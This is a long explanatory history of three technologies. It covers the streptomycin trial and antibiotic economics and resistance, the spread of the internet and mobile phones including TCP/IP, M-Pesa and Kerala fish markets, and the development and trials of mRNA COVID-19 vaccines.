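Britain could afford so little streptomycin that most patients would have to go without it. The Medical Research Council therefore felt justified in withholding the drug from one group in a trial, whose results it published in 1948. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to assign 55 tuberculosis patients to streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 to bed rest alone. Sealed envelopes kept doctors from reserving the drug for the patients most likely to recover. After six months, 4 of the 55 and 14 of the 52 had died.

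Most of the gain did not last. Researchers found that the bacteria had become resistant in most of the treated patients whose bacteria they tested. After five years, 32 of the 55 treated patients had died, compared with 35 of the 52 in the comparison group. A second trial found that adding another drug, para-aminosalicylic acid, made resistance much less common. If one bacterium in a million resists the first drug and one in a million resists the second, only about one in a trillion will resist both. Doctors still treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once.

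### How much of the fall in deaths came before antibiotics

In 1900 infectious diseases killed 797 of every 100,000 Americans. The rate had fallen to 283 by 1937, when sulfa drugs were just coming into wide use, and it reached 75 in 1952 and 36 in 1980 (Armstrong, Conn and Pinner, *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States During the 20th Century*, 1999). About two thirds of the fall between 1900 and 1980 therefore came before doctors had effective drugs for most bacterial infections. Cleaner water, sewers, safer milk, and better food and housing all contributed to this early decline.

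The death rate from infectious disease fell by 2.8% a year before 1937, about 8% a year from then until 1952, and 2.3% a year afterwards. The faster fall after 1937 is good evidence that antibacterial drugs saved many lives. Sampat cites an estimate that sulfa drugs alone added 0.4 to 0.8 years to American life expectancy between 1937 and 1943.

The British doctor Thomas McKeown argued in the 1970s that medicine had played a small part in the long decline of infectious disease. He estimated that streptomycin halved the number of deaths from tuberculosis in England and Wales between 1948 and 1971, but accounted for only 3.2% of the fall since 1848. The second figure is small because most of the fall had happened before 1948, so the first is more useful for judging the drug.

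### Why new kinds of antibiotics became rare

TIME reported in 1958 that antibiotics had come to account for more than half of American prescription sales by 1957. But so many companies made penicillin and streptomycin that prices collapsed, and Pfizer's president, John McKeen, called making them a way to "lose your shirt in a hurry". Companies looked instead for antibiotics they could patent and sell exclusively, such as the tetracyclines, which work against many kinds of bacteria. According to Sampat, large drug companies came to spend 30 to 35% of their sales on marketing and 10 to 16% on research.

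Most of the main classes of antibiotic date from the 1940s to the 1960s. Quinn counts no new class between trimethoprim in 1968 and linezolid in 2000. Companies introduced many antibiotics in between, but these worked much like older ones, so bacteria that resisted an older drug were often already partway to resisting the new one.

Part of the problem was scientific. Researchers searching soil kept finding the same substances, and newer methods yielded few leads. Between 1995 and 2001 GlaxoSmithKline ran about 70 large screens for chemicals that might act against bacteria, and only five produced a promising starting point for a drug.

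The other part was money. Patients take an antibiotic for days or weeks but may take a blood pressure drug for decades. A new antibiotic also has to compete with cheap old ones that still work for most infections, and doctors try to keep it in reserve to slow resistance.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion to develop an antibiotic and charges $5,000 per patient, and doctors reserve the drug for 10,000 patients a year. Ten years of sales would bring in $500 million, half the development cost. If doctors gave it to 200,000 patients a year, the company would recover its money in one year, but resistance would spread faster.

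Achaogen, a small American company, won approval for the antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018, sold less than $1 million worth of it that year, and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

Since 2022 the health service in England has tried paying a fixed annual fee of up to £10 million for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much it uses, so the companies have no reason to push for more prescriptions. The design is sensible, but £100 million over ten years from one country covers only a small part of the cost of a new drug, so other countries would have to pay too. *Reinventing the antimicrobial pipeline in response to the global crisis* goes further and proposes that the public, which already finances much of the research, should own the resulting drugs.

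### How use makes antibiotics less effective

Resistance to penicillin existed before the drug was used as a medicine. In 1940, before the Oxford team had treated any patients, Chain and his colleague Edward Abraham reported that some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin.

An antibiotic gives resistant bacteria an advantage by killing their competitors. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, of which 100 can resist the drug. If treatment kills all but 100 of the susceptible bacteria, the resistant share rises from one in ten million to one in two. The patient's immune system may clear the survivors, but if they spread to someone else, the same drug will be less likely to work. Antibiotics also favour resistant strains among the harmless bacteria in the gut, and these can pass their resistance genes to dangerous bacteria.

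Fleming warned of resistance in his Nobel lecture in December 1945. He feared that once anyone could buy penicillin in a shop, people would take doses too small to kill their bacteria. He imagined a man who treats his own sore throat this way and infects his wife with resistant bacteria, which kill her. Fleming was right about the danger, but taking more of the drug does not always prevent resistance. Longer courses also expose more bacteria to the drug, and doctors now recommend shorter ones for many infections.

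At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Companies responded with methicillin, a type of penicillin that the bacteria's enzyme could not easily destroy, but British researchers had found resistance to it by 1961.

According to the Pan American Health Organization's release *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide in 2023 was resistant to antibiotic treatment. The share was about one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean and one in five in Africa. Poorer countries often test only the sickest patients or those whose first treatment failed, so their figures may be too high. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40% of the pairings of bacteria and antibiotics that the World Health Organization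 monitors.

Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* that 4.71 million people died in 2021 with a resistant infection that contributed to their death. They estimated that 1.14 million of these people would have survived if the drugs could have treated their infections. The second figure better measures the harm from resistance itself.

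Deaths from antibiotic resistance numbered about 1.06 million in 1990 and have since grown more slowly than the world's population. They fell by more than half among children under five, largely because fewer children caught or died from severe infections of any kind, but rose by more than 80% among people over 70. Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million such deaths in 2050. A much-quoted projection of 10 million a year came from a 2014 British government review that relied on much rougher assumptions.

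### Overuse and lack of access

Laws to protect patients from dangerous drugs came fairly early. In 1937 an American company dissolved a sulfa drug in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962 it also required evidence that new drugs worked, partly because companies had been selling mixtures of antibiotics with little proof of benefit.

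Rules against overuse took longer, perhaps because the people who suffer from resistance are often not the ones who took the drug. By the 1950s penicillin was cheap enough for farmers to add to animal feed, which made healthy animals grow faster. The European Union ended the use of antibiotics to promote growth in 2006. The United States did so in 2017 for the drugs that matter most in human medicine, 72 years after penicillin reached its pharmacies. Doctors also overprescribe antibiotics, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that at least 28% of prescriptions for them to American outpatients are unnecessary.

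Many people who need an antibiotic still can't get the right one. Doctors usually reserve a group of antibiotics called carbapenems for serious cases, but some infections resist them. In 2025, the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, a non-profit, estimated that eight countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya, had about 1.5 million of these resistant infections in 2019, and that only about 7% of the patients received a suitable drug.

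Both problems can occur in the same town. A pharmacy may sell antibiotics without a prescription to people with colds, while the local hospital has no laboratory to identify a dangerous infection and no money for the drug that would treat it. Strict limits on sales would reduce unnecessary use, but could also stop people with pneumonia from getting treatment where doctors are scarce.

Naghavi and colleagues estimated that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. That is more than twice the 39 million deaths they expect resistance to cause in the same period.

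## The internet and mobile phones, 1969 to the present

Unlike antibiotics, which work less well as more people take them, a network becomes more useful as more people join it. The internet and the mobile phone both took a long time to reach the public, but then spread faster than the fixed telephone had. ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, carried its first message 26 years before private carriers took over the American backbone, and Bell Laboratories had a cellular telephone system 12 years before Americans could subscribe to one.

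### Packet switching and ARPANET

A telephone call in the 1960s occupied a circuit for as long as it lasted, even when nobody was speaking. Computers send data in short bursts, so a circuit between two of them would be idle most of the time. Packet switching divides the data into small blocks, labels each with its destination and lets blocks from many senders share the same lines. Suppose 100 computers each send data 2% of the time. Giving each its own circuit would take 100 circuits, but only two computers are sending at any moment on average, so with packet switching a shared line with the capacity of ten circuits is almost always enough.

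Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, worked out in the early 1960s how to split messages into small blocks and send them separately through a network. He wanted military communications to survive a nuclear attack. AT&T's engineers told him it would not work. Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory arrived at the same idea independently in 1965 and called the blocks packets.

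The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for ARPANET, the first large network of this kind, because it wanted researchers at different universities to share expensive computers. In October 1969 a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, sent the network's first message to one at the Stanford Research Institute. The receiving system crashed after two letters. An engineer at one of ARPA's contractors added email in 1971. Nobody had planned the network around it, but within a few years it made up most of the traffic.

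Graduate students wrote many of the first protocols, the rules by which the computers exchanged data. They circulated their drafts as "Requests for Comments", which other researchers could criticize and improve. Lean's Engine Reporter had spread designs among Cornish engineers in a similar way. But the protocol writers had less to lose by sharing, because ARPA paid most of them, while the Cornish engineers were competing for work.

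### The change to TCP/IP

By the early 1970s ARPA also had packet networks that used radio and satellites, but these could not exchange data with ARPANET. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published a solution in 1974, which they and others developed into a pair of protocols called TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each computer an address and passes packets from one network to the next until they reach their destination, though some are lost. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the sending and receiving computers. The sender numbers the data, the receiver acknowledges what arrives and puts it in order, and the sender resends anything missing. Because these two computers do this work, the networks between them can be of almost any kind.

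ARPANET's managers told every site to switch to TCP/IP on January 1, 1983. They had turned off the old protocol for a day in 1982 to show they were serious, but some sites still finished months late. The change was still much faster than AT&T's move to automatic switching. ARPANET had only a few hundred computers, expert users and one main funder. ARPA also paid the University of California, Berkeley, to include TCP/IP in its version of the Unix operating system, which many universities already used.

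### Entry without permission

The National Science Foundation (NSF) opened NSFNET in 1986 to connect universities to supercomputers. It became the backbone of the American internet, carrying traffic between regional networks. NSF's rules kept ordinary commercial traffic off the backbone, so private companies built their own networks and connected them to one another. When NSF shut down its backbone in April 1995, carriers such as MCI, Sprint and UUNET were ready to take over the traffic.

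*How the Internet Became Commercial* (2015), by the economist Shane Greenstein, describes much of the innovation as coming "from the edges", meaning from people and firms outside the established telephone and computer companies. The internet's protocols made this possible because anyone could read them and write software that followed them without paying for a licence. The carriers' equipment forwarded packets regardless of their purpose, so a new service worked as soon as two computers had the software. In the old telephone network, AT&T decided what services to offer, and until a regulatory decision in 1968 it could forbid customers to attach other companies' equipment to their lines.

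The World Wide Web is the best example of a new use of the internet that didn't require any carrier to change its network. Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer at the European physics laboratory CERN, proposed it in 1989 to help physicists find one another's documents, and he wrote the first browser and server himself. In April 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the software. A few weeks earlier the University of Minnesota had announced that it would charge some users for Gopher, a rival system that was then more popular, and developers began to leave it for the web. The fees probably weren't the only reason, because the web could also do more than Gopher.

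In 1993 students and staff at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that was easy to install and showed pictures alongside text. Several of them left to help start Netscape, whose browser dominated the market until Microsoft began giving away its own with Windows.

According to surveys compiled by the Pew Research Center, 14% of American adults used the internet in 1995 and about half did in 2000. The internet thus reached half of adults five years after the handover to private carriers and 31 years after ARPANET's first message. It spread quickly after 1995 partly because much of the complementary investment had already been made. Many households owned a computer, nearly all had a telephone line, and most Americans paid nothing extra for a local call, so they could stay connected for hours.

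Openness also made it easier to do harm. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled perhaps 6,000 of them, about a tenth of the internet by a rough estimate of the time. Within weeks ARPA funded an emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to such attacks. Laws about the internet's effects on the public came later. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, which helped the industry grow. The European Union's main privacy regulation took effect only in 2018.

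### How businesses used the internet

Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Greenstein studied business use of the internet in *Digital Dispersion* (2002), using survey data on 86,879 American workplaces with at least 100 employees. They separated simple use, such as email and browsing, from advanced use, such as selling online or connecting suppliers to the company's computer systems. By the end of 2000, about 88% of workplaces had at least simple use, but only about 12% had advanced use.

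Simple and advanced use also spread differently between cities and rural areas. In a later paper, the same three economists compared workplaces in the same industries and found that simple use was, if anything, more likely in rural areas. This makes sense, because email is worth more to a firm far from its customers. Advanced use that linked a firm to others was more common in cities, where it was easier to find programmers, consultants and suppliers who had done it before. A firm could adopt email in an afternoon, but online ordering might require it to rebuild its records of stock, prices and customers, much as unit drive had required factory owners to rearrange their machines.

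*The Internet and Local Wages* (2012), again by Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, found that advanced internet use was associated with substantial wage growth between 1995 and 2000 in only about 6% of American counties. These counties had more than 150,000 people and already ranked high in income, education and industries that used a lot of information technology. Average wages there grew by 28%, compared with 20% elsewhere, and advanced internet use accounted for more than half of the difference. In the other counties, the researchers found no clear relationship between advanced internet use and wage growth.

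These results suggest that the internet did not help remote places catch up in its first commercial years, although many people had expected it to. But the study ends in 2000, at the height of a boom in technology shares that raised pay in these kinds of counties. The researchers tried to rule out other explanations, but data from such a short and unusual period can't show whether the gap would have lasted.

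### The first cellular networks

Before cellular service, a mobile phone was a radio in a car. American Heritage's *Cell Phone Revolution* describes how the driver turned a knob to find a free channel, then gave the number to a switchboard operator. Each of the 26 major cities with the service had a waiting list. In New York at the end of 1983, more than 600 subscribers shared 12 channels and at least 2,000 people were waiting to join, according to Leinster's *Fortune* article *Mobile phones* (1984).

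Cellular networks overcame this shortage by using each channel in many parts of the same city at once. Engineers divide the city into cells, each with its own low-power antenna, and computers pass a call from one antenna to the next as the caller moves. Suppose a city has 280 channels, and each cell uses a seventh of them to avoid interfering with its neighbours. Each cell can then carry 40 calls at once, so 50 cells can carry 2,000 instead of 280. If the company later splits every cell into four, the same channels can carry 8,000 calls.

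Bell Laboratories had developed a cellular system by 1971, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) spent almost a decade on studies and hearings before it authorized two trials. Japan started commercial service in 1979 and the Nordic countries in 1981. The first full American service opened in Chicago in October 1983. A car phone then cost about $2,500 with installation, and calls cost 22 to 38 cents a minute plus a monthly fee. The only portable model cost more than $4,000.

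The FCC also limited each area to two carriers, one of them the local telephone company. The marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia reported in the mid-1990s that this produced much less price competition than the FCC had expected. Congress's investigators found in 1993 that the two carriers charged identical or nearly identical prices in at least two thirds of the areas. Competition increased when the government auctioned additional frequencies. According to the FCC's *Telecommunications @ the Millennium*, the share of Americans who could choose among three or more wireless providers rose from zero in 1994 to 94% in 1999.

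Even the companies that built the equipment badly underestimated the market. Time's *Shocker in 1980 Motorola had no idea where the phone market would* reproduces a forecast that a trade magazine printed in November 1980, in which Motorola predicted 207,399 phones in ten large American markets in 2000. It isn't clear whether Motorola meant subscribers or sales. By 2000, the whole country had 109 million wireless users. If only a fifth of them lived in those ten markets, that was about 22 million users, roughly a hundred times the forecast.

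Motorola made the forecast before commercial service existed in the United States, so it had no adoption curve to extrapolate. Forecasters did better once people could subscribe. Leinster expected the first eight metropolitan areas to have nearly a million subscribers by 1990. That was probably about right or somewhat low, since the whole country had about 5 million that year. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, counted more than 13 million American subscribers ten years after the launch and more than 60 million after fifteen.

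### GSM, prepaid billing and cheap handsets

Western European countries at first built several incompatible cellular systems, so a phone often stopped working at the border. In 1982 their telephone administrations set up a committee, the Groupe Spécial Mobile (GSM), to design a common digital standard. Operators from 13 countries agreed in 1987 to build it, and the first commercial GSM network opened in Finland in 1991. A manufacturer could then design one phone for many countries and spread development costs over far more sales. GSM also put the subscription on a removable chip, the SIM card, so customers could keep their number when they changed phones.

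GSM was less open than TCP/IP. Anyone could read the standard, but an operator needed a government licence to use the airwaves, and a manufacturer needed rights to other companies' patents. Motorola held many of these patents and at first offered them mainly to companies with valuable patents to trade. This suited large firms such as Ericsson, Nokia and Siemens and kept many smaller ones out. The United States let its carriers choose among several standards, so American phones were less interchangeable. But one of those standards, Qualcomm's CDMA, used a technique that networks around the world later adopted.

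Until the mid-1990s most mobile subscribers had a contract and a monthly bill, so operators wanted proof of income and a fixed address. Operators in Portugal, Italy, South Africa and elsewhere then began to sell credit in advance. Prepaid customers could not run up a debt, so operators did not need to check their income. Customers could also buy a few minutes at a time from a street stall. In most countries the caller paid for the whole call, so people without credit could still receive calls.

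Handsets also became much cheaper. By the mid-1990s, according to Sheth and Sisodia, the cheapest portable phones in the United States cost less than $100, and operators gave many away to customers who signed a contract. Prepaid customers usually had to buy their own, so the full price mattered more to them. In 2005 Motorola began supplying phones for less than $40 to operators in poorer countries.

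The world had about 11 million mobile subscriptions in 1990, about 740 million in 2000 and about 5.3 billion in 2010, according to the World Bank. These totals count SIM cards, and many people have more than one, so they overstate the number of people with a phone.

### Fish markets in Kerala

The economist Robert Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007), a study of sardine fishermen on the coast of Kerala, in southern India, is the best-known evidence that mobile phones helped poor people. A fisherman had time and fuel to visit only one beach market a day and could not find out prices at the others while at sea. One morning in January 1997, the crews of 11 boats found no buyers left at the market in Badagara and dumped their fish, while 27 buyers at markets within 15 kilometres were about to leave with nothing.

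Phone companies put up towers near the coast in three stages between 1997 and 2000, and the signal reached 20 kilometres or more out to sea. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing boats at 15 markets every week from 1996 to 2001. Before the phones came, the standard deviation of prices among markets on a typical day was 60 to 70% of the average price. Afterwards it was 15% or less. Fishermen had thrown away 5 to 8% of their catch for lack of buyers, and this waste nearly disappeared. Their profits rose by about 8%, and consumers paid about 4% less.

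The timing makes the study convincing. In each of the three regions, prices converged soon after phone service began, while prices in regions still without service kept varying as before. A general improvement in roads or incomes would not have followed the phone companies' schedule so closely.

It is less clear how widely the result applies. Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell returned to Kerala for *Revisiting the Fishers of Kerala, India* (2013) and argued that price information helped because of local conditions, such as how the markets worked and who was free to sell where. A fisherman who owes money to a buyer may have to sell to him even when prices are higher down the coast. Sardines are also an extreme case, since they spoil within hours and the catch varies greatly from place to place.

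Studies of other goods found smaller effects. Jenny Aker (2010) found that mobile phones reduced differences in grain prices between markets in Niger by 10 to 16%. Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten (2012) gave farmers in randomly chosen Indian villages a service that texted them crop prices and weather forecasts, and found no significant effect on the prices at which the farmers sold their crops. That trial tested an information service rather than phones, and many of the farmers may already have had other ways to learn prices.

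### Mobile money in Kenya

In 2007 the Kenyan operator Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which lets people send money by phone without a bank account. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a small shopkeeper, who adds the same amount to the customer's M-Pesa balance. The customer can then send money by text message to another person, who collects cash from another agent. Safaricom holds the customers' cash in bank accounts. Kenya's central bank let the service start before any law specifically covered it.

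Before M-Pesa, many workers in Nairobi sent money home by bus or with a friend. In an earlier study, the economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri found that illness, job loss and similar shocks cut consumption by about 7% in households that did not use M-Pesa. Households that used it could usually keep up their spending, partly because relatives and friends sent them money.

In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2% of the country's total, out of poverty and had helped 185,000 women move from farming to business or retail work. Almost every Kenyan household had an M-Pesa user by 2014, so they could not compare users with non-users. They instead based their estimates on repeated surveys of the same households from 2008 to 2014, comparing those that gained many M-Pesa agents within a kilometre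 of home between 2008 and 2010 with those that gained few. Consumption grew more where more agents had opened, especially in households headed by women.

Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere argued in a 2019 article in the *Review of African Political Economy* that Suri and Jack had ignored small businesses that failed or took customers from existing ones, people's debts from phone-based loans, and the profits that went to Safaricom's foreign shareholders. Business failures are a good reason to doubt that every woman who left farming was better off. They are a weaker objection to the poverty estimate, which is based on household consumption and so would probably already reflect losses from failed businesses.

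A bigger worry is that shopkeepers may have become agents in places that were about to prosper anyway. Suri and Jack found little sign of this in the households' earlier circumstances, but without a randomized trial they could not rule it out. M-Pesa probably did reduce poverty, though the figure of 194,000 households is a rough estimate.

### Leapfrogging

Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first adopting an older one. Most families in sub-Saharan Africa never had a fixed telephone, and the region has always had fewer than two fixed lines for every 100 people. A fixed-line company has to run a wire to each home, and it earns little if the households are poor and far apart. One mobile phone mast can serve thousands of people, and a company can put up the next one when it has enough customers to pay for it.

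The fixed telephone companies had also done little to win customers. Cairncross wrote in *Telecommunications Survey* in the late 1990s that fixed service was still a state monopoly in many countries. People often waited years for a line. Governments gave mobile licences to private companies, which usually had competitors and could start without taking over the old network. Customers in richer countries had already paid for most of the research and for the early, expensive handsets, so poorer countries could start with cheap equipment that worked well.

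Leapfrogging works best where people lack the older technology. Vodacom, South Africa's largest mobile operator, launched M-Pesa there in 2010 and closed it in 2016 after it attracted few users. Many more South Africans than Kenyans already had bank accounts and could withdraw cash in supermarkets, so the service offered them less.

Mobile phones still depended on other infrastructure. A mast needs electricity, often from a diesel generator, and a fibre-optic cable or radio link to the rest of the network. Millions of phone owners without electricity at home had to pay a shop to charge their phones. M-Pesa needed tens of thousands of agents with enough cash to cover withdrawals.

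To use the internet, people need a more expensive phone than they need for voice calls, money for data and usually the ability to read. Most people in poorer countries have also skipped the fixed internet connection. Mobile made up 84% of broadband connections in low- and middle-income countries in 2024, according to *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. But a phone with a small screen and a few gigabytes of data a month is a poor substitute for a home computer for writing a long report or taking a course.

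### Who is online in 2026

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates internet use every year. ITU (2026) puts the number of people online at 6.3 billion, or 76% of the world's population, with about 2 billion offline. It gives these figures for richer and poorer countries:

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
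| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly mobile data per subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

The first three rows are shares of people, and the last measures how much data subscribers use. Subscribers in high-income countries use about six times as much data as those in low-income countries, so internet use is more unequal than adoption.

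Lack of a network is no longer the main reason people are offline. ITU estimates that 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G network. Even if everyone in the remaining 3% is offline, 21% of the world's people, or about 1.7 billion, have coverage but don't use the internet. ITU's *Mobile network coverage* (2025) reports that the places with no network, or with only the older 2G, are all rural.

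GSMA (2026) reports a much larger number, 3.1 billion people who live within mobile broadband coverage but do not use mobile internet. This is partly because it includes people who get online only through a fixed connection. It also appears to include about 650 million people who use mobile internet only on a borrowed or shared device, judging by the totals in Newsbeast's *Mobile internet*, a Greek news report on the same study. According to Newsbeast, 70% of the 3.1 billion have no device of their own, but only about a third of the adults among them lack one. Many of those without a device must therefore be children, including some too young to use the internet at all, so the GSMA figure exaggerates the problem.

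Mobile broadband coverage can reach most people well before they use it, as it did in Africa. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens as Smartphone Affordability and Legacy Networks* reports that the share of people there without coverage fell from 41% in 2015 to 9% in 2024, while the share who had coverage but did not use mobile internet rose by nearly 20 percentage points to 64%. That share rose because operators built networks faster than people bought smartphones. The same figures imply that the share of Africans using mobile internet still roughly doubled, from about 14% to 27%.

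Mobile data has become cheaper. The typical price of a basic mobile data plan is now 1.2% of average income worldwide, though it is still 6.1% in the least developed countries. In GSMA's surveys in low- and middle-income countries, the cost of a handset is the largest barrier to getting online, followed by a lack of digital skills. Handsets may now be getting more expensive, because demand from AI data centres has pushed up the cost of memory chips and, with it, the price of the cheapest smartphones.

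## mRNA vaccines, 1961 to the present

COVID-19 vaccines spread even faster than mobile phones. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020, and by early November 2021 about half the world's people had received at least one dose, according to Our World in Data. Two of the main vaccines, one from Moderna and one from Pfizer and BioNTech, were the first approved products made with messenger RNA (mRNA). The companies developed them in less than a year, using methods that separate groups of researchers had worked on for decades.

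### What messenger RNA does

A cell stores its genes as DNA. To make a protein, it copies the gene for that protein into mRNA, and its protein-making machinery reads the copy, which soon breaks down. An mRNA vaccine contains mRNA for a protein from a virus. The recipient's cells make that protein for a short time, and the immune system learns to recognize it.

Most older vaccines contain a killed or weakened virus, or a protein from one. Manufacturers usually need large cell cultures to make them, which limits how fast they can respond to an outbreak, as the Nobel Assembly (2023) explained when it awarded the prize in medicine for work on mRNA. Enzymes can make mRNA in a tank without cells, and a company can change the sequence to make a different vaccine with the same equipment.

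*The mRNA vaccine revolution is the dividend from decades of basic science* (Casadevall, 2021) identifies two hurdles that mRNA vaccines had to overcome. First, the immune system treats mRNA from outside the body as a sign of infection and responds with inflammation. Second, mRNA is hard to get into cells, because enzymes in the body quickly destroy bare mRNA and the molecule is too large and too strongly charged to cross a cell's outer membrane easily.

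### How separate groups overcame the obstacles

In 1961, two groups published experiments in the same issue of *Nature* showing that mRNA exists. Researchers could not make whatever mRNA they wanted until 1984, when Paul Krieg, Douglas Melton and colleagues at Harvard used a viral enzyme to copy it from DNA. In *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (2021), the science journalist Elie Dolgin reports that Harvard did not patent the method. Krieg and Melton gave their materials to Promega, a laboratory supplier, and received modest royalties and a case of champagne.

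In 1989, Robert Malone and colleagues in San Diego reported that mouse cells took in mRNA mixed with droplets of fat and made the protein it encoded. The next year, Jon Wolff of the University of Wisconsin and colleagues, some of them from the same San Diego group, injected mRNA into the muscles of mice. According to *Recruiting In Vitro Transcribed mRNA against Cancer Immunotherapy*, Wolff's team had included bare mRNA only for comparison with a version in fat, but it worked too.

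In 1993, a French team used mRNA in fat droplets to produce an immune response to influenza in mice. But *mRNA-Based Personalized Cancer Vaccines* reports that most companies interested in mRNA vaccines left the field during the 1990s because stable preparations cost too much to make.

Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, kept working on mRNA despite repeatedly failing to win grants. She and her colleague Drew Weissman, an immunologist, wondered why laboratory mRNA caused inflammation when mRNA from mammalian cells did not. Mammalian cells chemically modify some of the nucleosides, or building blocks, in their RNA, so the two researchers tested mRNA with different modifications on immune cells. Some modifications, including replacing uridine with pseudouridine, almost eliminated the inflammatory response. They published this result in 2005 and later showed that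 modified mRNA also led cells to make much more protein.

The fat particles that now carry mRNA came mainly from research on a different kind of drug, made of short pieces of RNA that switch off a gene. To deliver this RNA, companies in Vancouver and elsewhere designed a fat molecule, or lipid, that is positively charged in acid and almost neutral in blood. In acid it binds to the negatively charged RNA and forms a particle. A cell takes the particle into a small acidic compartment, where the lipid becomes charged again and helps the RNA escape. In 2018 American regulators approved the first drug of this type, Onpattro, for a rare inherited nerve disease. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine uses a formulation based on Onpattro's, according to *Revisiting the lipid ratio in lipid nanoparticles*.

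The German company CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine provided a rough test of how much the modified nucleosides mattered. It used lipid particles but unmodified mRNA, and was only about 48% effective in a large trial in 2021. The comparison is imperfect because newer variants of the virus were circulating during CureVac's trial. Its dose was also lower, at 12 micrograms, compared with 30 for Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine and 100 for Moderna's. But side effects had kept CureVac from using a higher dose, and modified nucleosides might have reduced them.

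Companies used licences to combine the separate inventions. In 2010 the University of Pennsylvania sold exclusive rights to the Karikó–Weissman patents to Cellscript, a small supplier in Wisconsin, for $300,000. The low price suggests that few people expected mRNA to become a medicine. Dolgin reports that Moderna and BioNTech later paid Cellscript hundreds of millions of dollars for sublicences. BioNTech and Pfizer had an agreement for the lipids with Acuitas, a Vancouver company whose founders had worked on the earlier particles. Moderna developed its own lipid, but two other companies with roots in the Vancouver research, Arbutus and Genevant, said its particles still infringed their patents.

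### From genetic sequence to authorization

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. Moderna was able to design its vaccine within two days because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had been working with the company on vaccines for other coronaviruses. Government and university scientists already knew that the spike protein on the surface of the virus was the best target. They had also found two small changes that hold the protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, and the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines both used them.

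| Step | Moderna | Pfizer–BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteer injected | March 16, 2020 | April 23, 2020 |
| Large trial began | July 27, 2020 | July 27, 2020 |
| First efficacy result | November 16, 2020 | November 9, 2020 |
| First authorization | December 18, 2020 (US) | December 2, 2020 (UK) |
| Full US licence | January 31, 2022 | August 23, 2021 |

Britain authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine 326 days after the sequence appeared. That was 15 years after Karikó and Weissman's paper, 36 years after mRNA was first synthesized in a laboratory and 59 years after its discovery. The two vaccines were developed in under a year, using technology that had taken decades to develop. In *Abstracts of the 14th C1-inhibitor Deficiency and Angioedema Workshop* (2025), Karikó uses the longer count and credits hundreds of scientists. The shorter count is still useful for predicting how fast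 companies could make another mRNA vaccine, at least against a virus whose proteins scientists understand equally well.

### The two large trials

Unlike the first steamboats and airplanes, the vaccines had to meet strict safety rules before they reached the public, and the companies had to show in large trials that they worked.

Pfizer and BioNTech randomly assigned 43,548 people aged 16 and over to two injections, three weeks apart, of either the vaccine or salt water. Moderna did the same with 30,420 adults and a gap of four weeks. Neither the volunteers nor the staff who assessed them knew who had received the vaccine. The main results were based on the number of people who fell ill with confirmed COVID-19 at least one week after the second Pfizer–BioNTech dose, or at least two weeks after the second Moderna dose.

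| | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy | 95.0% | 94.1% |

Efficacy is the percentage by which the vaccine reduced the rate of illness. Because the two groups in each trial were nearly equal in size, it can be estimated from the case counts, which give about 1 − 8/162, or 95%, for Pfizer–BioNTech. Fewer than one in 2,000 vaccinated people fell ill during the trial, so 95% efficacy does not mean that 5% of them did.

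The trials couldn't finish until enough participants had caught the virus, so the severe autumn wave helped speed them up. In the Pfizer–BioNTech placebo group, about 0.9% of people became ill in roughly two months. If the virus had been a tenth as common, reaching the same number of cases would have taken many more months or a much larger trial.

The results were strong evidence that the vaccines prevented illness for a few months. They could not show how long protection lasted, and neither trial was designed to measure how well the vaccines stopped people from infecting others. The companies offered the vaccine to the placebo groups after authorization, which was fair to the volunteers but ended the long-term comparison. Protection against infection fell as time passed and new variants spread, while protection against severe illness lasted longer.

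### Who paid before the results were known

A vaccine maker normally finishes one stage of testing before it pays for the next, and builds large factories only once the vaccine looks likely to succeed. In 2020 these stages overlapped. Moderna began its large trial before its middle-stage trial had finished. Moderna and Pfizer both made doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as it came in. American regulators still wanted at least half of the volunteers to have about two months of safety data after their second dose.

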